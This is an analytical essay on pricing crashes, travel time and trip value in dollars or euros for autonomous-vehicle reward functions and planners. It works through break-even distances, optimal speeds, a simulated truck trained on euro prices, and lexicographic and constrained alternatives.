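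They suggest basing the reward on what the passenger gains from being at the drop-off point. That gain is generally smallest when the point is far from both the start and the destination. It also depends on the errand. Someone going to a pharmacy for urgent medicine loses more by being dropped off short of it than someone going there for a snack, and the car is unlikely to have information about the passenger's errand.

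The simplest approximation credits the whole value of the trip on arrival. With a realistic crash penalty, this hardly changes the break-even distance, because half a fare is a few dollars and a crash costs about $100,000. The approximation matters more for breakdowns and abandoned trips, which have no large penalty to outweigh the difference.

### Whether to drive

With both prices in dollars, the break-even distance P ÷ r becomes

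km per crash = cost of a crash ÷ net value of the trip per km

The net value of a kilometre is what the passenger would pay for it, minus the cost of running the car. If a crash costs $100,000 and the net value is $0.50 per kilometre, driving is worthwhile only if the car averages at least 200,000 km per crash.

The official average cost of a crash, across all crashes in 2019, was $96,200. That is about $121,000 in 2024 dollars if it rises in line with the value of a statistical life, which is now $13.7 million in USDOT's presentation. Running costs are about $0.35 per kilometre. USDOT's standard values don't include the value of a trip, but fares give a rough estimate of it. The average Lyft price is about $17.40 in 2023 dollars, and the table shows what it implies for three assumed trip lengths.

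| Assumed trip | Fare per km | Net value per km | Break-even distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | $3.49 | $3.14 | 39,000 km |
| 10 km | $1.74 | $1.39 | 87,000 km |
| 20 km | $0.87 | $0.52 | 231,000 km |

A paying passenger values the ride at the fare or more, so these distances may be too long. They may also be too short, because the passenger usually has another way to travel, and this car adds only the difference in value between the two. If a bus or another taxi would do almost as well, and the net gain is $0.10 per kilometre, the break-even distance is 1.2 million km, less some allowance for the crashes that the bus or taxi would have had.

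### How fast to drive

For a car already on the road, the cost of a kilometre that depends on speed has two parts, time and crashes. Let w be the value of an hour of the car's time, v its speed and C the cost of a crash. Suppose the number of crashes per kilometre is a × v^k, where a describes how dangerous the road and the driver are, and k describes how steeply risk rises with speed. The cost per kilometre is then

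w/v + C × a × v^k

Driving faster shrinks the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to v is zero:

−w/v² + k × C × a × v^(k−1) = 0

Multiplying by v and rearranging gives crashes per kilometre, a × v^k, equal to w ÷ (kCv). Turned upside down, that is

km per crash at the best speed = k × C × v ÷ w

With k = 2, C = $100,000, v = 50 km/h and w = $20 an hour, the answer is 500,000 km between crashes. A car that crashes more often than that at 50 km/h should slow down, and one that crashes less often should speed up if the law allows it.

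Changes in speed limits offer one way to estimate k. Van Benthem (2015), in *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?*, studied American highways where the limit rose by 10 mph. Traffic sped up by 3 to 4 mph, accidents rose by 9 to 15 per cent and fatal accidents rose by 34 to 60 per cent. If cars had been travelling at about 62 mph (100 km/h), the midpoints of these ranges give k = ln(1.12) ÷ ln(1.056), or about 2, for all accidents, and about 7 for fatal ones. The ends of the ranges give values of k from 1.4 to 3 for all accidents.

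The formula assumes that the average crash costs the same at every speed, but the average cost rises with speed because k is 7 for fatal crashes and only 2 for the rest. The formula can account for this if k describes how the total cost of crashes per kilometre rises with speed. That k is an average of the separate values, weighted by each kind of crash's share of the cost. Deaths make up about 30 per cent of US crash costs, so k is roughly 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 2, or 3.5. These estimates are for highways, and k may differ on city streets.

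The next table uses $33.14 for an hour of the car's time and a speed of 50 km/h.

| Cost of a crash (2024 dollars) | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 (economic losses only) | 45,000 km | 91,000 km | 158,000 km |
| $121,000 (average of all crashes) | 183,000 km | 365,000 km | 639,000 km |
| $224,000 (average police-reported crash) | 338,000 km | 676,000 km | 1.18 million km |

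The bottom row is the best one to compare with police records. American drivers travel about 800,000 km between police-reported crashes, which is between the last two figures, although their average speed isn't 50 km/h.

Leaving pain and death out of the crash cost divides every distance by about four. The same choice decided the result of a Michigan study of higher speed limits, described in SSTI's *Are higher highway speed limits worth it?* (2016). Crash costs were the most important factor in the study, and the higher limits produced a net benefit when those costs were purely economic.

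The best speed is v = (w ÷ (kCa))^(1/(k+1)). If better software halves the crash risk at every speed and k is 2, the best speed rises by 26 per cent. The distance per crash at the best speed is proportional to v, so it also rises by 26 per cent, instead of doubling. Most of the safety improvement is traded for shorter travel time. A designer who wants to keep the full improvement needs a speed limit as well as a price.

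### A worked example on a real road

van Benthem gives accident counts for Oregon's rural interstates before their limit rose in 1987. Cars drove 2.9 billion miles a year on them and had 1,010 accidents, of which 24 were fatal, 111 caused an incapacitating injury and 240 a lesser one. The Department of Transportation values a fatal crash at $14.8 million, an incapacitating injury at $1.25 million, a lesser injury at $246,900 and a damage-only crash at $9,500. If each injury accident hurt one person and the remaining accidents only damaged property, the total is $560 million a year. That is $554,000 per accident, more than four times the national average for all crashes, or $0.12 per kilometre.

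Fatal accidents account for 63 per cent of this cost, which makes k about 5. At 100 km/h, driving 1 per cent faster saves about 0.33 cents of time per kilometre and adds about 0.6 cents of crash costs, so the cars were going too fast. The two amounts balance at about 90 km/h, or 56 mph. Van Benthem's analysis, which also counts fuel, pollution and health, puts the best speed limit slightly below 55 mph. The calculation here combines today's prices with 1980s crash rates, and the best speed for a safer modern car would be higher.

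The best speed also depends on the road. Oregon's rural interstates had 35 accidents per 100 million miles and its other main rural highways had 99, but the limit on both was 55 mph. If k is 2 and everything else is equal, the best speed on the other highways would be 29 per cent lower than on the interstates.

### The same prices as a reward

At $20 an hour, a time step of 0.1 seconds costs $0.00056, and a $100,000 crash costs as much as 180 million steps, or 5,000 hours of driving. With the official figures, a step costs $0.00092 and a crash costs as much as 131 million steps, or about 3,650 hours.

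The rewards that penalize time use very different ratios. In Isele's left-turn reward, a collision counts as much as 200 seconds of delay. The official ratio is about 66,000 times as large. In the LeTS-Drive reward, a collision at walking pace counts as much as 39 minutes, and the official ratio is about 5,700 times as large. This second comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because a collision at walking pace costs less than the average crash. The gap is larger still for rewards that give credit for distance. The recent ones break even at less than half a kilometre per crash, compared with 39,000 km or more in the table of fares.

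A complete reward in dollars for a 10 km trip could have these terms:

- on arrival, the fare of $17.40 plus $6.63 for the expected travel time
- for each 0.1-second step, −$0.00092
- for each metre, −$0.00035
- for a collision, −$121,000, or a figure that depends on severity

The $6.63 avoids counting time twice. Passengers decide what to pay knowing roughly how long the ride will take, so the fare is already net of the value of that time. A reward that also charges for every second has to add back the value of the expected time. At 50 km/h, a successful trip earns about $14 after running costs, a parked car earns nothing, and the car must complete about 8,700 trips per crash to break even.

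The same prices determine when a car should wait. A one-second pause costs just under a cent, so it is worthwhile if it removes a crash risk of more than 1 in 13 million. Under the complex reward in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, the same pause was worthwhile for a car five seconds from its goal only if it removed a risk above 1.3 per cent. A driving system is unlikely to estimate a risk of 1 in 13 million reliably for a single manoeuvre, so in practice a system using official prices would pause for any danger it can detect, as long as a short pause removes the danger.

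In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, Goodall (2016) proposed that automated vehicles choose manoeuvres by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its magnitude, and pointed to the official values of life and time as possible magnitudes. Those values were then $9.4 million per life and $13.30 per hour, so one death equalled about 707,000 hours. With the 2026 values, it equals about 628,000 hours.

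### What people's speeds reveal

Economists have also inferred the price people put on a life from the speeds they choose. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), in *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life*, studied the 1987 federal decision to let states raise the limit on rural interstates from 55 to 65 mph. In the states that raised it, speeds rose by about 4 per cent, or 2.5 mph, and fatality rates by about 35 per cent. Drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death.

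A state that accepted this trade presumably valued the hours more than the life. At the average hourly wage, the hours were worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, so the states' decisions imply that figure as an upper limit on the value of a life. Its sampling error is about a third of that amount. In their working paper, Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2002) also estimated the value itself from the differences between states that did and didn't raise the speed limit. These estimates were mostly below $1.54 million but very imprecise.

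The hours are more informative than the dollars because C and w appear in the formula for the best speed only as the ratio C ÷ w. From an observed speed, we can therefore infer how many hours people trade for a crash, but not what an hour or a crash is worth in dollars. If an hour is worth half the average wage instead of all of it, the upper limit falls to $0.77 million. Measured in hours, a life is worth about five times as much at the official prices as it was in the trade the states accepted.

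Driving faster uses more fuel per kilometre, so the amount that drivers slow down when petrol prices rise shows how much they value their time. Wolff (2014) used hourly data on speeding to estimate this value at about 50 per cent of the wage. Drivers also slow down to avoid crashes and fines, so Wolff examined how much those motives bias such estimates.

A larger problem is that drivers don't bear the full cost of their speed. Van Benthem compared similar roads within California, Oregon and Washington after some of those roads got higher limits in 1987 and 1996. Comparing whole states, such as New Jersey and Iowa, risks confusing the effect of the limit with other differences between them. The study counted nonfatal accidents, fuel and pollution as well as time and deaths, and found that the social costs of the higher limits were two to seven times the benefits.

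Many drivers still gained. Driving faster was worthwhile for a driver who valued a statistical life at $6.0 million or less. For a government counting everyone's losses, it was worthwhile only at a value below $0.9 million, or below $2.0 million if the government ignored the effects of pollution on adults' health. Most of the people a speeding driver might injure or expose to fumes had no say in the choice of speed, so a crash penalty inferred from that choice would leave out much of the harm to them.

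Drivers also overestimate the time they save by driving faster. *The private (unnoticed) welfare cost of highway speeding behavior* describes this as a "time saving bias" that leads people to drive faster than is good even for themselves. Over 10 km, going from 50 to 60 km/h saves two minutes, while going from 100 to 110 saves only 33 seconds. If a driver expects to save two minutes by going from 100 to 110, an economist who assumes the driver expects 33 seconds will infer a price for crashes that is less than a third of the one the driver had in mind.

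## Driving rewards and planners that have used money

If every outcome of a drive has a price in the same currency, a designer can add the prices up without choosing any weights. Knox and colleagues proposed such a reward in 2021, defined as the expected change in net profit that a drive causes, summed over everyone it affects. They noted that software for trading shares and collecting taxes already learns from rewards in currency, but they knew of no driving system that did. One group has since trained a simulated truck using a reward priced in euros. Designers of planners, which choose a manoeuvre or route by comparing predicted outcomes, have also tried adding up outcomes in money.

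### Whose profit

A drive affects passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, and anyone walking, cycling or living nearby. When a reward adds up the effects on all of them, payments between them cancel out. A $20 fare costs the passenger $20 and earns the operator $20, which leaves the passenger's benefit from the trip minus the fuel, wear and time it used. An insurance payout also cancels, because it moves a loss without making it smaller. A company's own accounts, by contrast, include the fare and the premium but leave out any harm the company doesn't have to pay for.

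Knox and colleagues found two outcomes especially hard to price. One is breaking the law, which can lead to fines, hours lost to police and courts, and possibly prison. These consequences have no obvious common unit, and some of the harm may already be counted in the collision term. (A fine cancels in a sum over everyone because the government receives it, but the harm that the law is meant to prevent still counts.) The other is the passenger's experience. Braking later than passengers would like can frighten them even if the car was never in danger. The operator could ask passengers to rate each ride, but self-reports are biased, so Knox and colleagues suggest looking at whether passengers use the service again.

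### A truck with prices in euros

*Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a 40-tonne truck driving among 15 cars on a simulated highway. The learned policy chooses a following gap of one, two or three seconds, adjusts the desired speed or changes lane, and conventional controllers carry out the choice. An episode ends after 2.2 km, or earlier if the truck hits something, leaves the road or reaches 500 steps, most of which last one second.

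The reward uses these prices:

- €50 an hour for the driver
- €0.50 per kilowatt-hour of electricity
- €1,000 for a collision, a near-collision or leaving the road
- €2.78 for arriving

The arrival price is the cost of an ideal trip plus a 20 per cent profit. At a steady 22 metres per second, the trip takes 100 seconds and uses 1.85 kilowatt-hours, so it costs €1.39 for the driver and €0.93 for electricity. An ideal trip therefore earns a profit of about 46 cents.

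The €1,000 is the part of an insurance claim that the truck's owner pays. It leaves out the insurer's share and the victims' uncompensated losses. The US regulator's average cost for a large-truck crash without injuries is $49,398, roughly fifty times as high.

Even so, this reward is far stricter than the ones measured in points. A truck has to drive about 4,700 km per crash to do as well as one that stays parked and earns nothing, compared with about 1 km under the strictest of the older rewards. Much of the difference comes from the thin profit margin, since a kilometre of driving earns only 21 cents after costs and a crash costs €1,000. If the crash price were €100,000, the break-even distance would be about 470,000 km, which is in the range of what human drivers cover per crash.

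The truck trained on these prices averaged 2.39 metres per second, about 9 km/h, and arrived on 3.6 per cent of its runs. The researchers then multiplied the arrival reward by 10 and by 36 and kept the other prices the same. The next table gives the break-even distances for an ideal trip. Its last column applies the original prices to the trained truck's results, but leaves out near-collisions because the published results don't count them separately.

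| Arrival reward | Break-even against parking at zero | Break-even against idling until time runs out | Arrived | Crashed or left the road | Average speed | Result per run at true prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €2.78 | 4,700 km | 300 km | 3.6% | 3.0% | 2.39 m/s | −€37 |
| €27.80 (×10) | 88 km | 69 km | 1.0% | 2.2% | 1.56 m/s | −€29 |
| €100.08 (×36) | 24 km | 22 km | 98.8% | 0.8% | 18.24 m/s | −€9 |

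The largest multiplier cut the first break-even distance by a factor of about 200, but the truck trained with it was the safest of the three. It crashed or left the road about once in 270 km, compared with once in 29 km for the truck trained on the true prices. A reward that lets less distance make up for a crash can still lead to fewer crashes if the truck fails to learn to drive from the other rewards.

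### Why the truck crept

The researchers explain that a profit of 46 cents is too small a signal for the truck to learn to reach the target. Discounting made the signal even smaller. The best of the three trucks needed about 126 steps and €3.58 in running costs to get through the traffic. Without discounting, such a trip returns −€0.80 at the true prices and standing still for 500 steps returns −€6.94, so driving is better by about €6.

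The researchers' discount factor of 0.99 reduces the arrival reward from €2.78 to €0.78 by the time the truck arrives. The whole trip then has a return of about −€1.26, compared with −€1.38 for standing still. Driving is better by only €0.12, and one crash in about 4,000 trips is enough to cancel that advantage. The best truck crashed or left the road on one trip in 125, so standing still would have given it a higher discounted return.

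Multiplying the arrival reward by ten raises the discounted gain from driving to about €7, a gain that one crash in 74 trips would cancel. The best truck crashed less often than that, so it would have gained by driving. But a truck that is just starting to learn crashes far more often, and it probably learned to creep before it could learn to drive, like the beginners that stay parked under a high collision penalty. With the multiplier of 36, it would take a crash on about one trip in 19 to cancel the gain from driving.

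The multiplier mainly changed whether the truck should drive. Without discounting, it has no effect on the trade between time and crashes, because a €1,000 collision equals 20 hours of the driver's pay whatever the truck earns on arrival. (At the official American prices, a crash equals about 3,650 hours of a car's time.) Discounting makes the multiplier affect that trade, because each second of delay near the destination reduces the arrival reward by 1 per cent, which is €1 with the multiplier. The driver's pay for that second is 1.4 cents, so training rewarded saving time much more than the driver's pay would justify.

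At the true prices, all three trucks lost money. The best one lost about €8.80 a run, €8 from crashes and €0.80 because the trip itself cost more than it earned. The researchers report that its running cost of €3.58 was lower than the €3.85 for the simulator's built-in driver, but those figures cover only energy and the driver's time. Crashes cost more than twice as much as those two combined, even with each crash priced at only an insurance excess.

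The researchers also trained the truck on a conventional reward in points, which gives up to 1 per step for speed and subtracts 10 for a collision, so a collision cancels the reward from about 250 metres of driving. The truck arrived on 97.8 per cent of runs and crashed or left the road on 1.6 per cent, twice the rate of the truck with the multiplied arrival reward. The same architecture could therefore learn to drive this highway, and the difficulty came from the prices in the money-based reward.

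### Dividing the costs by distance

The researchers also tried to get the truck moving without a multiplier. Driving faster saves on the driver's pay but uses more electricity, so they divided both costs at each step by the metres covered in that step. This divides the costs by 22 at 22 metres per second but only by 2 at 2 metres per second, which makes creeping expensive compared with driving at normal speed.

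With this change, the truck arrived on about 73 per cent of runs, compared with 2.5 per cent for a truck trained the same way without it. It crashed or left the road on 3.5 per cent of runs instead of 6.2 per cent. These are averages over five trained trucks. Introducing the costs in three stages made almost no difference to the arrival rate.

The resulting reward is no longer in money, because it adds euros per metre to euros. The running costs of an ideal trip fall from €2.32 to about 0.11, while the arrival reward stays at 2.78, so the break-even distance against a parked truck falls from 4,700 km to about 820 km. This distortion is much smaller than that of the multiplier of 36, but the resulting truck was also much worse. At the true prices, it lost about €37 a run, the same as the truck that crept, because its additional arrivals earned about €2 a run and its crashes cost €35.

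### Leaving the weights open

Knox and colleagues mention another option for costs that change, such as the price of petrol or electricity, which is for the software to learn about each cost separately and combine them after training. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) applied this idea to a slightly heavier truck on a 3 km highway. Its reward has three parts, all in euros. The first gives €4.41 for arriving and subtracts €1,000 for a collision, the second subtracts the driver's pay, and the third subtracts the cost of electricity.

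As in reward conditioning, a single network receives the user's weights, here three that add up to 1. Training runs in 100 rounds of 10,000 steps. Each round, the program finds the weights at which its existing policies seem to fall furthest short of the best possible result, and trains with those about half the time. The rest of the time it uses weights from earlier rounds, so that the network keeps what it has learned about them. A separate rule blocks any lane change when the gaps are too small, whatever the weights.

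After training, Pathare and colleagues tested 500 weightings with five runs each and kept the policies that no other policy beat on both energy and time. The table shows the slowest of these policies, the cheapest one that always arrived, and the fastest.

| Traffic | Policy | Average speed | Energy | Driver | Total | Arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Slowest | 1.63 m/s | €0.16 | €2.79 | €2.95 | 0% |
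| None | Cheapest to arrive | 21.15 m/s | €1.76 | €1.98 | €3.74 | 100% |
| None | Fastest | 23.03 m/s | €2.35 | €1.80 | €4.15 | 100% |
| Medium | Slowest | 1.41 m/s | €0.12 | €2.78 | €2.90 | 0% |
| Medium | Cheapest to arrive | 20.81 m/s | €1.94 | €1.96 | €3.90 | 100% |
| Medium | Fastest | 22.09 m/s | €2.16 | €1.85 | €4.01 | 100% |
| Heavy | Slowest | 1.65 m/s | €0.16 | €2.80 | €2.96 | 0% |
| Heavy | Cheapest to arrive | 19.44 m/s | €1.71 | €2.06 | €3.77 | 100% |
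| Heavy | Fastest | 20.49 m/s | €1.84 | €1.95 | €3.79 | 100% |

The costs are close to what theory predicts. On an empty road at constant speed, the combined cost of energy and the driver's pay is lowest at 24.04 metres per second, where the trip costs €3.68. This calculation leaves out crashes, so that speed is best only for a truck that never crashes.

The collision rate is zero for every policy in the table because the researchers excluded any policy that crashed during its five runs. This was reasonable, because a truck that crashes early uses little energy and driver time, and would look cheap. But five runs cover only 15 km, and a policy that crashes on one run in ten has a 59 per cent chance of finishing all five without a crash. In medium traffic, the cheapest truck that always arrived made a profit of 51 cents a run, so it would need about 2,000 runs without a crash, or 5,900 km,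 to pay for one €1,000 collision. The results show how energy trades against time, but not how either trades against crashes.

The collision price and the arrival reward are in the same part of the reward, so the weights can't change their ratio, but they can change the break-even distance. With equal weights and an ideal trip, that distance is about 4,100 km. If the running costs have zero weight, a crash cancels the arrival rewards of only 227 trips, and the distance falls to about 680 km. If the running costs have more than 1.2 times the weight of arriving, even a perfect trip scores below zero, so the truck scores better by staying parked. An operator who changed the weights only to save electricity could therefore also change the crash rate at which driving breaks even.

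The trucks drive slowly for the same reason as before. The discount factor here is 0.98 per step, which shrinks the arrival reward from €4.41 to about 26 cents over a trip in medium traffic. With equal weights, which reflect the true prices, creeping until time runs out therefore has a higher discounted return than arriving. Arriving becomes better only when its weight is a little more than twice that of the running costs, so this choice of weights has the same effect as the multiplier of 36.

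### Planners that price crashes and delay

A planner avoids some of these training problems because it doesn't have to crash to learn that crashes are expensive. It needs an estimate of the crash risk for each option and a price for each outcome.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing the safety-efficiency balancing of automated vehicle car-following*, choose how closely an automated car should follow the one in front by weighing the risk of a crash against the value of the time lost by keeping a longer gap. The crash risk takes in the probability of a crash, its likely severity and its cost in money, while the loss of time is certain but small. They tried the method on recorded vehicle movements at two sites, and the car's behaviour changed in the expected direction as they varied the inputs.

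At the official American prices, following 10 metres further back at 20 metres per second delays a car by half a second, which costs about half a cent. The longer gap is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a crash on that trip by more than 1 in 26 million.

The answer also depends on whose time counts. Liu and colleagues ran their method with a selfish scope, which counts only the car's own delay, and with a systemwide one. If 20 cars queue behind the first and all arrive half a second later, the delay costs about ten cents, and the longer gap has to reduce the risk by more than 1 in 1.25 million to be worthwhile. Counting everyone's time therefore justifies following more closely than counting only the passenger's. Counting everyone's injuries justifies a longer gap, so a designer who includes other people's time or injuries needs to include both.

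Liu and colleagues also intend the calculation as a legal defence. Under the Hand Rule, a test of negligence in American law, a person has to take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of a loss to someone else multiplied by the size of that loss. A manufacturer that chose its following distance this way could show that it had weighed the cost of the precaution against the expected loss. The defence would work only if the crash price covered the other party's full loss, so an insurance excess like the truck's €1,000 would not be enough.

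Goodall discusses a patent Google received in 2015 that uses a similar calculation. In its example, an automated car is waiting behind a large truck that blocks its view of the traffic light. The car could move into the left lane to see better, which carries some risk. The patent lists what could go wrong and multiplies the size of each harm by its probability.

| Event | Size of harm | Probability | Penalty |
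|---|---|---|---|
| A large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle in the left lane hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The camera loses its current view | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses its current view | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| The move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% if the car plans to turn | 50 |

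The penalties add up to 8 if the car is going straight and 58 if it plans to turn right, so the car needs a much stronger reason to change lanes before a turn. The four crash risks together contribute only 6.5.

The sizes are in example points, not money, and Goodall says they may not match anything used in practice. They still make hitting a pedestrian count as much as disrupting 2,000 right turns. If each disrupted turn delays a car by two minutes, or about $1.10, the total delay is worth $2,200. The severity-based estimate for hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h was $2.24 million, about a thousand times as much. Goodall mentions published injury costs as an alternative to the example points.

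The table includes harm to the pedestrian as well as to the car, but it doesn't show who bears each loss. This matters in another patent Goodall describes. An automated car in the middle lane, between a truck and a small car, moves away from the truck towards the small car, presumably because a crash with the small car would do less harm overall. The total risk falls, but the people in the small car face more of it.

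One advantage, according to Goodall, is that investigators could read such a table after a crash, trace why the car acted as it did, and correct a probability or a price. A learned policy such as the truck's has no comparable table, even if its reward is in euros.

### Planners that price only one side

Other planners have no penalty for delay. *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018) simulates a car approaching a crosswalk partly hidden behind a parked vehicle. The planner estimates the probability that someone is crossing and chooses a fraction of the normal speed to drive at. It gets 100 points for reaching the end of the 60-metre path, and loses 50 for failing to yield to a pedestrian and 5 for driving faster than 6 metres per second when it can't see whether anyone is crossing. A collision has no separate penalty.

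When a pedestrian stood behind the parked vehicle, the car slowed to about 2 metres per second and crept forward until it was too close to steer around the vehicle. Thornton describes the car as too conservative. It couldn't find a path past the vehicle because its steering software plans a shorter distance ahead at low speed. The reward also did little to keep the car moving, because it didn't penalize time spent waiting or creeping. Under a simpler rule, which slowed the car in proportion to how much of the road it couldn't see, the car got past the parked vehicle but then sped up and narrowly missed the pedestrian.

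Thornton, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, derive a controller for the same problem from people's expectations that drivers will be safe, obey the law and get where they are going. They tested it on a real car on a closed course. Thornton's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), takes the design through two rounds, both with tests on a vehicle. *A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) describes a version of the crosswalk reward with terms for legality, safety, efficiency and smoothness. The efficiency term rewards speed when no pedestrian is present. The reward therefore covers the passengers' interest in arriving as well as the pedestrian's safety, but a designer still has to choose how many points each is worth.

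In *Don't Get Yourself into Trouble! Risk-aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, Mokhtari and Wagner (2021) use dollars in a planner that chooses a route, a day or a time of day. For each second of a trip, the planner multiplies $10 million by the number of pedestrians within 20 metres and by the probability of an accident, and adds up the results. They took the $10 million, their price for a life, from recommended insurance coverage for company vehicles. The formula in effect assumes that an accident would kill every pedestrian nearby.

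They tested the planner on three routes between two points in the CARLA simulator, at seven times of day on each day of the week. It usually chose the route that avoided the crowds around shops and offices. It chose the least risky route in 98 per cent of cases, the best day in 88 per cent and the best hour in 72 per cent. On weekdays at 5 p.m., when crowds left work, the risk on some routes was twice the average.

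The $10 million did not affect any of these choices. The planner has no price for time, distance or a cancelled trip, so every option's total is a multiple of the same $10 million, and a value of $1 would have produced the same ranking. Mokhtari and Wagner make this point to defend their assumptions. They also chose the accident probabilities arbitrarily, because they had no data on automated vehicles. These probabilities matter more than the $10 million because they vary with the crowd, the weather and the time, and different ones could change the ranking.

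The planner counts only harm to pedestrians, not passengers' injuries or time. Because it puts no price on time, it would accept a detour of any length to avoid any risk, as long as the detour itself was less risky. The price of a life would start to affect its choices if delay had a price too. At the official value of a car's time, a five-minute detour costs $2.76, so with a life valued at $10 million, the detour is worthwhile only if it prevents, on average, more than about one death per 3.6 million such detours.

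Mokhtari and Wagner recorded no collisions with pedestrians in their experiment. This was mainly due to a separate learned controller that handled braking and acceleration, since the car also avoided collisions on the crowded routes.

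## Objections to a single price for crashes

Many people think that no number of successful trips should outweigh a crash. A reward in dollars lets enough trips outweigh any crash. At about $14 a trip and $121,000 a crash, 8,700 trips are enough.

### Safety strictly before progress

A lexicographic objective ranks policies the way a dictionary orders words. It compares them on safety first, and looks at progress only if they are equally safe. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, work out what such a ranking assumes. Their "Safety First" axiom concerns an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. For any two gambles p and q between safe outcomes, and any probability ε above zero,

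ε × (unsafe outcome) + (1 − ε) × p is worse than q

Suppose an axiom ranks any chance of an unsafe outcome below no chance at all. If the unsafe outcome is a crash, the axiom makes a trip with a one-in-a-billion chance of crashing worse than staying parked forever. This contradicts continuity, the assumption that guarantees a break-even point. Driving stays worse than parking until the crash risk is exactly zero, so the ranking has no break-even distance.

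Shakerinava and colleagues note that an ordinary reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. For example, if the available policies differ in crash risk by at least one in a million, and in progress by at most 10 points, any penalty above 10 million makes the safest policy score highest. But that penalty could be too small if a new policy is safer by only one in a billion.

Shakerinava and colleagues say that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be uncommon in practice. Driving always involves some risk, so a vehicle that must avoid all risk stops moving. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) call this the freezing robot problem in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*.

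Even if a defender of strict priority applied it only once the car is on the road, the car would wait an hour at a junction for the smallest reduction in risk. Goodall describes a more dangerous result, in which a car that must avoid pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third might accelerate for a 1 per cent chance of missing another vehicle, even though braking would have led to a much milder collision.

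Designers who use a strict ranking therefore loosen it. In *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Czarnecki (2018) trained a simulated car at a busy junction and ranked safety above traffic rules, comfort and speed. The safety score falls by 1 for a collision, or when the car is less than three seconds from one and getting closer. At each step, the car keeps every action whose expected safety score is within 0.2 of the best, then chooses among them using the lower-ranked objectives. If only collisions counted and future penalties were not discounted, the car could add up to 20 percentage points to its crash risk for even a tiny gain in speed, but could not exceed that limit for any gain. Li and Czarnecki used 0.2 during training, then adjusted the safety threshold by hand before testing.

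The allowance applies at every step, so the losses can add up. The method guarantees only that the total safety score falls short of the best possible score by no more than the allowance divided by one minus the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, that limit is 20 points, equivalent to 20 collisions.

The ranked objectives still produced a better driver than a weighted sum. After 30 hours of training, the weighted-sum car collided in 32.9 per cent of 1,000 test episodes, and the ranked car in 10.9 per cent. Another ranked car, which estimated the danger from each nearby vehicle separately, collided in 3.6 per cent. Li and Czarnecki tried other weights without much improvement, though they accept that good ones may exist. Separate objectives probably helped because each network had a smaller problem to learn, which is a reason to train them separately however they are later combined.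 Other attempts to rank objectives have gone less well. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that earlier methods lacked theoretical guarantees and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

### A limit on crashes instead of a price

A designer can also set a maximum crash rate and maximise progress within it. Constrained reinforcement learning does this. Let R be a policy's expected return, C its expected number of crashes and d the limit. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) gives the standard formula, which in this notation is

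min over λ ≥ 0, max over policies: R − λ × (C − d)

Here λ is a Lagrange multiplier, as in Li and Okhrin's method. For any fixed λ, the term λd is constant, so the best policy maximises the return minus λ for each crash. That is a weighted sum with a crash penalty of λ, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) accordingly interprets the multiplier as the "price" of violating the constraint. The algorithm finds λ after the designer chooses the limit.

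At the solution, λ is also the return the policy would gain if the limit allowed one more crash. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calls this a shadow price, the value of one more unit of a limited resource.

The earlier model of speed shows what a limit implies in dollars. Suppose crashes per kilometre are a × v^k, the limit is h crashes per kilometre, and an hour of the car's time is worth w. The car drives as fast as the limit allows, and the multiplier is

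λ = w ÷ (k × h × v)

This is the equation for the best speed with λ in place of the cost of a crash. Suppose an hour is worth the official $33.14, k is 2 and the limit is one crash per 500,000 km. If the car reaches that limit at 50 km/h, λ is about $166,000, so a designer who set the limit without thinking about money has still valued a crash at that amount.

The implied price varies with the road. On a road four times as dangerous, the car meets the same crash limit at 25 km/h, and λ doubles to about $331,000. A fleet that uses both roads could allow one more crash on the dangerous road, prevent one on the safer road, and save about $166,000 worth of time without changing the total number of crashes. A single price or a single limit on the whole fleet removes this waste. But people who live beside the dangerous road would then be exposed to more crashes than the separate limits allowed.

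A limit also doesn't reward the car for being safer than the limit requires. Once the car is well within the limit, the multiplier is zero, so the car gains no reward by slowing down for a tenth of a second, even if that would prevent a crash. A designer can avoid this by combining the limit with a price per crash that applies below it.

Limits on an average can also produce odd policies. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that the best policy under such a limit may have to act at random, and may depend on where trips start. For example, safe trips in quiet suburbs leave more of a fleet's crash allowance for the city centre. If those trips stopped, the cars in the city centre would have to drive more cautiously, although nothing on their own routes had changed. Under standard assumptions, weighted sums and strict rankings avoid both problems, because they always have a non-random policy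 that is optimal from every starting point.

The main advantage of a limit is that regulators can compare it with crash records. In *Automated Driving Safety*, Böddeker, von Wendorff and colleagues use accident statistics to set an acceptable level of risk for pedestrians who may step out from a hidden spot beside the road. They observe that even safe drivers accept some of this risk to keep traffic flowing. A limit based on such statistics therefore includes the trade human drivers already make.

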